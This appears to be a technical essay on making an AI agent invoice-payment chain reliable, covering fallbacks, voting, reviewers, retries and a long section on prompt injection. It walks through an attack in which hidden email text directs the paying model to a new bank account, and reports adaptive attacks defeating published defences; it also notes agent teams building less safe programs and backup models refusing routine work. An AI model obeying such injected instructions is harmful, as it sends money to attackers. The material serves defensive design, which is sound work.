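| A person | No other fallback is left, or the outcome of a payment is unknown | The email, the completed steps, the failure and any conflicting values |

A fallback has to be triggered by the kind of fault it can fix. Switching to a second provider of the same model helps during an outage but probably won't correct a misread amount, because the model is likely to misread it again.

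The payment step needs the most care. If a payment request times out and the harness switches to another payment service, it is retrying the payment. An idempotency key works only at the service that stored it, so the second service would treat the payment as new. The harness has to reconcile with the first service before it switches.

A reduced service avoids this risk by delaying some work. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes how this works for a database, where copies answer read requests and a queue holds new writes until the main database returns. In the invoice chain, steps 1 to 4 could run as usual while payments wait. Before releasing the payments, the harness should check the suppliers' bank accounts again in case any have changed.

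### What a change of model can break

The rest of the chain often depends on the old model, even though changing the model's name may take only one line of code. Engineers tune a prompt for one model, and the same words can have a different effect on another. In search experiments by Chandradevan and colleagues, some models accepted a tool's message that it had found nothing reliable, while two Claude models often answered from memory instead. A backup model that does the same might invent a bank account where the main model would have reported that none was available.

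Providers also use different formats for tool calls and results. If the chain switches models after step 3, its history already contains a supplier lookup, which the harness has to translate so the new model can match the result to the call. If the translation loses that link, the model may repeat the call, which is harmless for a lookup but not for a payment.

Models also differ in what they refuse. A backup might reject a routine payment reminder, or carry out a request that the main model had good reason to refuse. When a model refuses just before the payment step, asking a person is safer than looking for a more permissive model.

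Context length can prevent the switch. If the email, contract and tool results take up 300,000 tokens and the backup accepts only 200,000, the harness has to cut something, and cutting the oldest text first would remove the invoice.

Switching models between steps avoids many of these problems. The harness can then give the new model a short structured record of the invoice fields, their sources and the actions already taken, instead of the whole conversation. The company can also test the backup on a set of saved invoices whenever it changes the prompt or either model.

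### Amazon's objection

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks and traces the argument to an internal document from 2006.

The main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The website had begun to show shipping speeds, which came from a supply-chain database. To protect the database, each web server kept recent answers in a cache, a separate program for temporary storage. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, taking down the whole website and stopping Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

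Gabrielson argues from such cases that a fallback runs so rarely that its bugs can stay hidden for years, and by then the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. Tests seldom reproduce the overload under which it will have to run. The fallback is also usually worse than the main method in some way, or engineers would use it all the time. Amazon prefers to put the effort into making the main method more reliable, or to return the error and let the calling program handle it.

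The same thing could happen with models. If a large provider fails, many of its customers may switch to the same competitor within minutes. A company that has hardly used its account there may have a request limit too low for a normal day's invoices.

By contrast, engineers at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, recommend adding fallbacks to calls between services, because retries and healthy copies of a service can't help when the connection itself has failed.

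Gabrielson recommends that a service with an unavoidable fallback run both methods all the time and treat both as valid sources, for instance by choosing between their results at random. Amazon then calls the arrangement failover, its term for switching between equivalent copies. A company with 200 invoices a day could send one in twenty, or ten a day, to its backup model. It would then probably notice a change in the backup's tool-call format within a day. If the backup gets 90 per cent of invoices right and the main model 95 per cent, this raises the overall failure rate by 0.25 percentage points, or one extra wrong invoice every two days. The extra errors are a real drawback, but they seem acceptable if an outage would otherwise stop all payments.

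### When the agent has to find the detour

Engineers can write fallbacks into the harness or leave the agent to find another route. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested how well agents do this. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The researchers first drew each task as a graph, with tools as points and arrows showing which tool needs another's output. This let them list every valid route before a model wrote the request in everyday language. The graphs have four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks each:

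- **C1:** a single line of tools with no alternative.
- **C2:** one step has a substitute, which may be a single tool or a short series of tools.
- **C3:** several tools together can replace several others.
- **C4:** a longer task combines several such choices.

Each task ran once without faults and once with each of four kinds of failure. A recovery meant retrying after a transient fault, and after a permanent one either taking another route or, if none existed, stopping. The rates below are averages over nine models whose prompt warned that tools might fail:

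| Failure | Example | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled and transient | "Service unavailable" on the first call | 81% |
| Signalled and permanent | "Tool permanently removed" on every call | 38% |
| Silent and transient | A negative price on the first call | 28% |
| Silent and permanent | A negative price on every call | 18% |

In the second row, which matters most for fallbacks, the agents received an explicit error and still recovered in fewer than four in ten cases. They did best when a direct substitute existed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recovered from 61 per cent of signalled permanent failures at level C2, but only about a third at C3 and C4. At C1, where the right response was to stop and report the problem, it did so in 26 per cent of cases.

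The silent failures in ToolMaze were also easier to notice than many real ones, because they were designed to be exposed by common sense, which would catch a negative price but not an amount of €1,340 for a €1,840 invoice.

The warning told agents to check whether tool results made sense, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and instructed them to stop if none did. It raised the recovery rate for signalled permanent failures from 29 to 38 per cent. The gain on a combined score for task success, recovery and efficiency ranged from 1.0 point for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 20.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 42 per cent of the tasks with faults, compared with 77 per cent of the tasks without them.

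Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery. Six models from different developers are weak evidence of a trend, and the closed models gained the most from the warning. Still, the results support writing the important fallbacks into the harness, especially where an agent has to stop before a payment.

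### Matching the remedy to the fault

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests a harness that classifies each failure, chooses a remedy, checks the result and stops when it has used up its allowance. After a timeout, the harness first retries, then tries an equivalent tool. It corrects rejected requests, searches again when data is old, and checks conflicting data against an independent source. If these remedies fail, it offers a reduced service or asks a person.

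The researchers ran 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools at six rates of injected faults. The targeted method succeeded in 98.8 per cent of runs, retries alone in 94.5 per cent, and starting again with a new plan in 93.8 per cent. The advantage was largest when each method had only one attempt at recovery:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Failed runs, retry only | Failed runs, new plan | Failed runs, targeted recovery |
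|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In runs with a fault, targeted recovery succeeded in every case of stale data, compared with 73 per cent for retries. When tools were unavailable, targeted recovery succeeded in 75 per cent of cases and retries in 64 per cent. Removing the step that classified failures lowered overall success in runs with a nonzero fault rate from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent, the same drop as removing targeted recovery.

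These results show how much a correct diagnosis helps, but not how often a harness would make one in practice. The researchers designed both the faults and the rules for treating them, so each fault had a suitable remedy. In a small test with a live model, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so their completion rates did not differ. The targeted method also needed about 45 per cent more calls than retries alone. For a company whose faults are mostly brief outages, ordinary retries would provide much of the benefit.

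### What a vote adds

Instead of waiting for a failure, the chain can ask several sources at once and take the majority answer. Suppose three models each extract the right amount from 90 per cent of invoices, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The failure rate falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent. Now suppose the models share half their failures, so that all three fail together on 5 per cent of invoices, such as badly blurred scans. To keep each model's total at 10 per cent, each has to fail on about 5.3 per cent of the remaining invoices, independently of the others. At least two of the three then fail on about 0.8 per cent of those, which gives:

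P(majority wrong) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents shared failures in the same way. More voters hardly help:

| Voters | Failure rate, independent errors | Failure rate, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's failure rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

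The calculation assumes that all the wrong voters agree. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that if their answers differ, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. If three models return three different amounts, there is no majority, and the harness could send the invoice to a person. But the models may all make the same mistake, such as reading a blurred 8 as a 3.

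### How far models share their errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people on 1,000 examples. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth comes from this formula, where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors:

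effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation to the panel could never raise this figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. On two further sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

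Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the votes of five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

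Comparing voting with the best model is a little unfair, because a company may not know in advance which model will be best on its invoices. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. However, the paper also warns that models from different companies may have learned from much the same data.

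Using different models reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Failures were less correlated in groups of different models than in copies of one model, while varying the prompt made almost no difference. Voting still brought less than half the gain it would have if errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so replacing weak voters with strong ones may increase shared errors.

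Disagreement between models can be more useful than the result of their vote. In Kohli's main test, the models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 examples and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. On the rest, the majority was right about 63 per cent of the time. A company could therefore send disputed invoices to a person first. It couldn't treat agreement as proof, though, because the models were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the examples they agreed on, while nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

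The sources also need different evidence. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that models sharing a prompt template or a set of retrieved documents can fail in the same way. Three models reading the same blurred scan can all misread an amount, but a single model could catch the error by checking the purchase order in the company's own records.

### Voting over a million steps

The most impressive result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. For each move, the system asked a small model repeatedly until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p on each vote and a single wrong answer takes the rest, a required lead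 of k gives:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves. The required lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues combined voting with a filter that discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. When they repaired the formatting instead, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would explain. Even in the successful run, one move needed 18 rounds of votes for no obvious reason. Every prompt contained the correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

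The same formula shows that voting can make errors more likely on a hard step. If the model has only a 40 per cent chance of giving the right answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing it to 23 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2 per cent. *LEAD* (2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a few moves are much harder than the others. The model kept making the same mistakes on those moves, and extra votes didn't help. Letting the model look several moves ahead worked better because it added information about where a move would lead.

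An invoice chain has few steps but probably a wide range of difficulty. Before adding voters to the contract check, a company should find out whether the same contracts fail every time. If they do, the voters will mostly repeat the mistake.

### Reviewers who each check one part

A reviewing agent judges another agent's result instead of producing its own. It can share the first agent's errors, and it may also leave a problem for someone else to handle. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this second risk by giving the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers). All agents in a team used the same Claude model.

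One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task didn't predict how its teams would behave on the other.

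The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close it either.

In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one programmer then took responsibility for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, teams came close to that level with every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

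Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams tested the complete program less often, found fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they found. After the researchers accounted for these differences, a single agent's estimated advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation was much weaker on the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

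Both tasks involved a choice between conflicting goals and used only Claude models, so the results may not apply to misread invoices. But an invoice chain could easily have the same gap if one reviewer approved the extracted fields, another approved the contract check, and neither compared the final payment with the original invoice. A single reviewer should therefore see the original email and the complete payment request, work from a written list of conditions, and have the authority to stop the payment.

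## The case for treating every output as untrusted: adversarial text in a chain

A reviewer who compares the payment with the original invoice can catch an agent's mistake, but the invoice itself may be fraudulent. The email that carries it may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in data to redirect the model that reads it.

Injection works because the company's instructions and the sender's text reach the model in the same form. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) write the model's output as F(p‖d), where p is the prompt, d is the data and ‖ means the harness joins them into one text. Nothing in that text enforces a boundary, so a sentence in d can have the same effect as a sentence in p.

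Security engineers therefore assume that any output derived from outside text may contain an attacker's words. They put more effort into limiting what those words can cause than into getting the model to recognise them.

### From an email to a payment

Suppose an attacker poses as a known supplier and sends an invoice with a passage that directs the model to use a different bank account. The extraction step's output has a field for free-text remarks, so the model copies the passage there. Steps 3 and 4 find a real supplier and a real contract with the right price. In step 5, the model can read the remarks and has the authority to pay. If it follows them, the attacker gets the money without any tool returning an error.

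The passage also gets separated from its source as it moves through the chain. If separate agents handle extraction and payment, the payment agent receives the text as the extraction agent's output, with no sign that it came from a stranger's email. Hostile text can also enter at other steps. A supplier may have typed part of its database record into a web form, and the other party to a contract may have drafted it.

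One precaution is to track where text came from. Jacob and colleagues mention systems that label data as trusted or untrusted and use a monitor to keep the two apart. In the invoice chain, everything a model writes after reading the email, including the extracted fields, would also be labeled untrusted.

### Attacks that adapt to the checks

An attacker can tailor a false total to pass later checks, whereas a model that misreads €1,840 as €1,340 makes the same error whatever the checks are. The attacker can make the net amount and tax add up to the false total, use a genuine supplier's name and repeat the total wherever code might look for it.

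Majority votes lose much of their value for the same reason. If 2 per cent of malicious emails mislead each of three models, and the models' errors are independent, about 0.12 per cent mislead a majority. But an attacker with access to similar models can try many versions of an email and send only one that misleads all three.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how well published defences hold up against this kind of search. They attacked 12 defences, some against injection and others against users who try to obtain forbidden content. In their main method against injection, a program generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and had a language model vary the best ones. Against detectors, the score included the detector's own confidence that the text was malicious. The results for some of the injection defences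 were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt set trusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on example attacks teaches the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
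| MELON | The system runs the model twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a benchmark's fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting had let through as little as 1 per cent and Meta SecAlign 2 per cent.

MELON is similar to the second sources that reliability engineers use. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from text in those results. The attackers got past this check with text that took effect only in the first run.

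Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

These attackers had generous computing budgets, and some knew more about the defence than a fraudster would. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. But they show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop new ones. Many successful texts looked like ordinary business notes, which a detector can't flag without also flagging honest mail. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

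### How reliability features can help an attacker

An engineer who adds retries wants at least one attempt to succeed, and an attacker wants the same. If each attempt has probability p of misleading the model and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 2 per cent per attempt, five attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, and fifty with about 64 per cent. Independence tends to overstate the risk of a long series, because targets, like invoices, vary in difficulty. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates from the security firm Gray Swan for a model released in 2025:

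| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

An attacker can try again by sending new emails, but the harness may also give the attacker more attempts by retrying. If it rereads a suspicious invoice twice because the output failed a check, the attacker gets three chances from one email, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 5.9 per cent at the same rate. A retry after a broken connection doesn't add a chance, because no model output arrived the first time. When a security check stops an email, the harness should set it aside for a person and not retry. It also shouldn't send the sender a detailed explanation, because an adaptive attacker needs that feedback.

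A fallback can send requests to a model that is easier to mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a setup in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a safety classifier stops a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. In one test of coding agents, the older model handled about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful injection occurred in those requests, and none in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

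The classifier may have sent the more aggressive attacks to the older model, so this isn't a fair comparison. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, the success rates were almost the same, at 0.06 per cent through the fallback and 0.07 per cent directly. Fable 5.2, released in November, uses the same fallback, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing. In the invoice chain, a sender could trigger the switch on purpose, so the company should test the backup against injections as thoroughly as the main model.

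Error messages can carry hostile text back into the model's context. Suppose the accounting system rejects a payment reference and quotes it in the error. When the harness passes the error to the model, the attacker's words appear in a message from the company's own software. Returning only an error code and the name of the faulty field avoids this.

An attack can persist in saved progress after the original email is gone. A run that resumes from a checkpoint reloads the injected text, and a system that replays recorded outputs repeats any that the attack altered. If an agent keeps notes on suppliers for future runs, one email can affect invoices that arrive months later. After discovering an attack, the company has to delete everything derived from the email and restart from a point before the chain read it.

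### Injection results from 2026

AI developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and tests from 2026 suggest that this works well against known attacks. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark built with model developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. The edition in the September system card had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, single attempts succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result among other developers' models, with a 9.2 per cent attack success rate after 15 attempts. Most others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent.

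After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 per cent when it was coding and none when it used structured tools. An invoice chain that calls tools is closest to the structured-tool scenario.

The results also depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for the model after 15 attempts, compared with 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8 per cent, with more scenarios and attacks in the benchmark and with fallbacks included.

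Adaptive attackers did much better. Gray Swan trained one against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering. Probes are extra checks for injected instructions in tool results, run before the model acts on those results.

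| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model. The July system card had reported an attack success rate of 0.56 per cent for Opus 5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tests. For a company relying on it, that figure was a better measure of the attacker's strength than of the model's resistance.

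Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it attacked, and a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets 200 attempts unnoticed. That seems fair for a single company's invoice chain, but it is less reassuring for a widely used product, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

Browser agents resisted attacks better. With probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Without these safeguards, 2.64 per cent of attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.3 per cent. The attacks came from earlier tests on another model, so they were not adapted to the safeguards.

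The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* in response to a similar result of zero in July. The browser result held up in the later test, but the coding results show that it doesn't extend to agents in general. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). New models can also be less resistant to injection than earlier ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for placing a decline in Mythos 5's resistance beneath a reassuring headline.

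### Separating the reader from the payer

Training a model to resist injections makes them less likely to work, but doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the invoice chain, the email must be read by a model that cannot make payments, and none of the sender's text can be passed to the model that pays.

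This arrangement is called privilege separation. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and cannot act. A privileged model chooses the actions and sees only what the harness passes to it. In the programmer Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, an early version, the quarantined model stores its results in variables that the privileged model can pass on but not read. The harness could use such a variable to put the sender's remarks into the accountant's notification.

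Opaque variables don't help when a decision depends on the content, such as the amount of an invoice. Jacob and colleagues therefore allow four types of value to cross: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, and choices from a fixed list that the engineer has vetted. None of these can hold an instruction. Software enforces the types and limits the length of lists, since a long series of numbers could encode text.

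The researchers built three agents in this way. The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The calendar agent received a list of time slots from the other person's emails. The bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the numbers of suspicious files and lines instead of the bug report.

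| Agent | Task success, undefended | Task success, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Each agent faced only one injection text, so the zeros mainly show that the software enforced the rule. The guarantee comes from the design, as long as no other route carries free text to the privileged model.

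With the defence, the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, because categories and line numbers can't convey everything a bug report explains. The other two agents showed no measurable loss. Every design also needs at least two models and some work to choose the fields. The loss should be small for standard invoices, which are more like meeting requests than bug reports. A letter disputing an invoice is more like a bug report, and a company might prefer to give it to a person.

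### Well-typed values can still be false

A number can't contain an instruction, but an email can still lead the quarantined model to report €18,400 for an invoice of €1,840, and the amount will pass as a valid number. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. A forged invoice with a false total could have the same effect without an injection.

The next question for each field is therefore who controls its value. For the invoice chain, the answers might look like this:

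| Field | What crosses to the payment step | What the sender could still falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A number from the company's own supplier list | Which supplier it is |
| Amount | A number no higher than the contract allows | The amount, up to that limit |
| Due date | A date | How soon the company pays |
| Invoice number | An opaque variable | The number, to make an old invoice look new |
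| Bank account | Nothing, because the harness takes it from the supplier record | Nothing through the email |

This works for the bug-fixing agent because its file numbers point to the company's own code. A false number can send the agent to the wrong place but can't add hostile text. A false supplier number is limited in the same way, as long as the harness passes on only the needed fields from the record and leaves out any description the supplier wrote.

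The invoice number needs special care because it forms part of the idempotency key. If an attacker resubmits a paid invoice as 4471-B, the accounting system will treat it as a new debt. Checking the contract or purchase order for the amount still owed would catch this, but rereading the email would not.

### Limiting and approving payments

Least privilege means giving each part of the chain only the access it needs. The extraction model needs no tools. The payment tool should pay only the accounts on file for existing suppliers and refuse amounts above the contract price. If code outside the model enforces these limits, they hold even when an injection fully controls the model. The worst result is then a wrong payment to a real supplier, which the company has a good chance of recovering.

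These limits fail if the same chain can edit supplier records, because an attacker could change the account and then send the invoice. Creating suppliers and changing bank details should therefore require a separate process with a person's approval. That person should confirm the new account by calling a number already on file, not one from the email.

Requiring approval ensures that a person decides, but that person can still make the wrong decision. A model that has read the email might summarise the payment misleadingly, so code should build the approval screen from the actual request and show the account, the amount and any difference from earlier payments. The approval should apply only to that exact request, so a retry with a different amount or account needs new approval.

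Approvals also become less effective when people see too many of them. An accountant who has to confirm 200 routine payments a day will probably start approving them without checking, so it makes sense to require approval only for new accounts, unusual amounts and payments that no contract supports.

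## Does a repeated attempt give the model a fresh chance?

A company retries a failed step in the hope that a later attempt will succeed, just as an attacker who can try many times will probably succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. A contract check that is right 90 per cent of the time would then fail three times in a row on one invoice in a thousand.

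Even when the harness detects every failure, real attempts can fall short of this for two reasons. First, the record of a failed attempt usually stays in the context, where it can lead the model into further mistakes, a problem engineers call context contamination. Second, some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries. Clearing the context before a retry might solve the first problem, but it would waste money on tasks the model can't do.

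### Yang's restart model

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, describes contamination with two success rates. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Every later attempt has a failure in its context and succeeds with a lower probability, p₁. A task remains unsolved after K attempts only if the first attempt fails and the K − 1 later ones fail too:

P(all K fail) = (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

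Subtracting this from 1 and rearranging gives Yang's formula:

P(success within K attempts) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

The first term is the probability that the first attempt succeeds, and the second is the probability that it fails but at least one later attempt succeeds. If p₁ equals p₀, the formula reduces to the one for independent attempts.

Yang tests the model on results from Verdent, a coding agent. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* covers 500 real software problems, each with tests that check the fix. The agent solved 76.1 per cent of them on the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6 per cent within three (1 − 0.239³). Yang's model matches the observed 81.2 per cent if p₁ is 0.113, which would mean that one failure cuts the chance of success from 76 to 11 per cent.

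The fit is exact because Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2 per cent figure, so the fit is not evidence for the model. It is also unclear whether the failed attempts were in the context. Verdent describes up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue, which Yang takes to mean a shared context, but a later Verdent post, *Claude Sonnet 5*, describes pass@3 as trying something, rolling back after a failure and trying again.

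### The same numbers without contamination

Now suppose that every attempt starts fresh but the tasks differ in difficulty. The agent always solves 69.3 per cent of them, solves 13.6 per cent half the time and never solves the other 17.1 per cent. This mix produces both of Verdent's figures:

One attempt: 0.693 + 0.136 × 0.5 = 0.761

Three attempts: 0.693 + 0.136 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.812

More attempts wouldn't settle the matter, because another mix of tasks matches Yang's model for every value of K. In this mix, the agent always solves 73.1 per cent of tasks and has an 11.3 per cent chance on each attempt at the other 26.9 per cent. The share still unsolved after K attempts is 0.269 × 0.887ᴷ, which equals Yang's 0.239 × 0.887ᴷ⁻¹ apart from rounding. Any version of Yang's model in which p₁ is lower than p₀ can be matched in the same way, so total success rates alone can't show whether contamination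 occurs.

In a mix of easy and hard tasks, a failure suggests that the task is hard. This lowers the expected success of the next attempt, even though the failure has no effect on that attempt. In the first mix, 23.9 per cent of tasks fail on the first attempt, and most of these are tasks the agent never solves. A second attempt at the tasks that failed succeeds 14 per cent of the time, and if that fails too, a third succeeds 8 per cent of the time.

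Differences in task difficulty are clearly large enough to matter. Yang also cites two coding agents that started afresh on each attempt. USEagent's success rate rose from 33.2 per cent on one attempt to 49.5 per cent within five, but would have reached 86.7 per cent if the attempts had been independent. OpenHands rose from 26.8 to 44.1 per cent, compared with an expected 79.0 per cent. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty and does not include them in the model, but the same explanation could account for Verdent's result.

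Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent eight times from scratch on each of 150 tasks from the same benchmark. It succeeded in 68 per cent of runs. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about seven tasks in all eight runs and almost certainly every task at least once. Instead, it solved 77 every time and never solved 28. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of those 28, since Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, labels it flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

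The pattern also holds in much larger collections. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents in four settings. The similarity between outcomes of attempts at the same task ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means they always match and values near 0 mean they are no more alike than outcomes of attempts at different tasks.

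### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The two explanations make very different predictions about what happens if the harness clears the context after a first failure. With Verdent's figures, the second attempt should succeed at these rates:

| Explanation | Failed attempt stays in the context | Harness clears the context |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, with all tasks equally hard | 11% | 76% |
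| The first mix of tasks, without contamination | 14% | 14% |

A researcher could collect many first failures and retry each task several times with the failed attempt in context and several times without it. To ensure that only the context differs, the researcher should restore the files to their original state before every retry and mention this in the prompt. A third version could replace the failed attempt with irrelevant text of the same length, because a long context can cause errors by itself. Contamination from the failed attempt and differences in task difficulty may well both contribute to repeated failures, since they can occur together.

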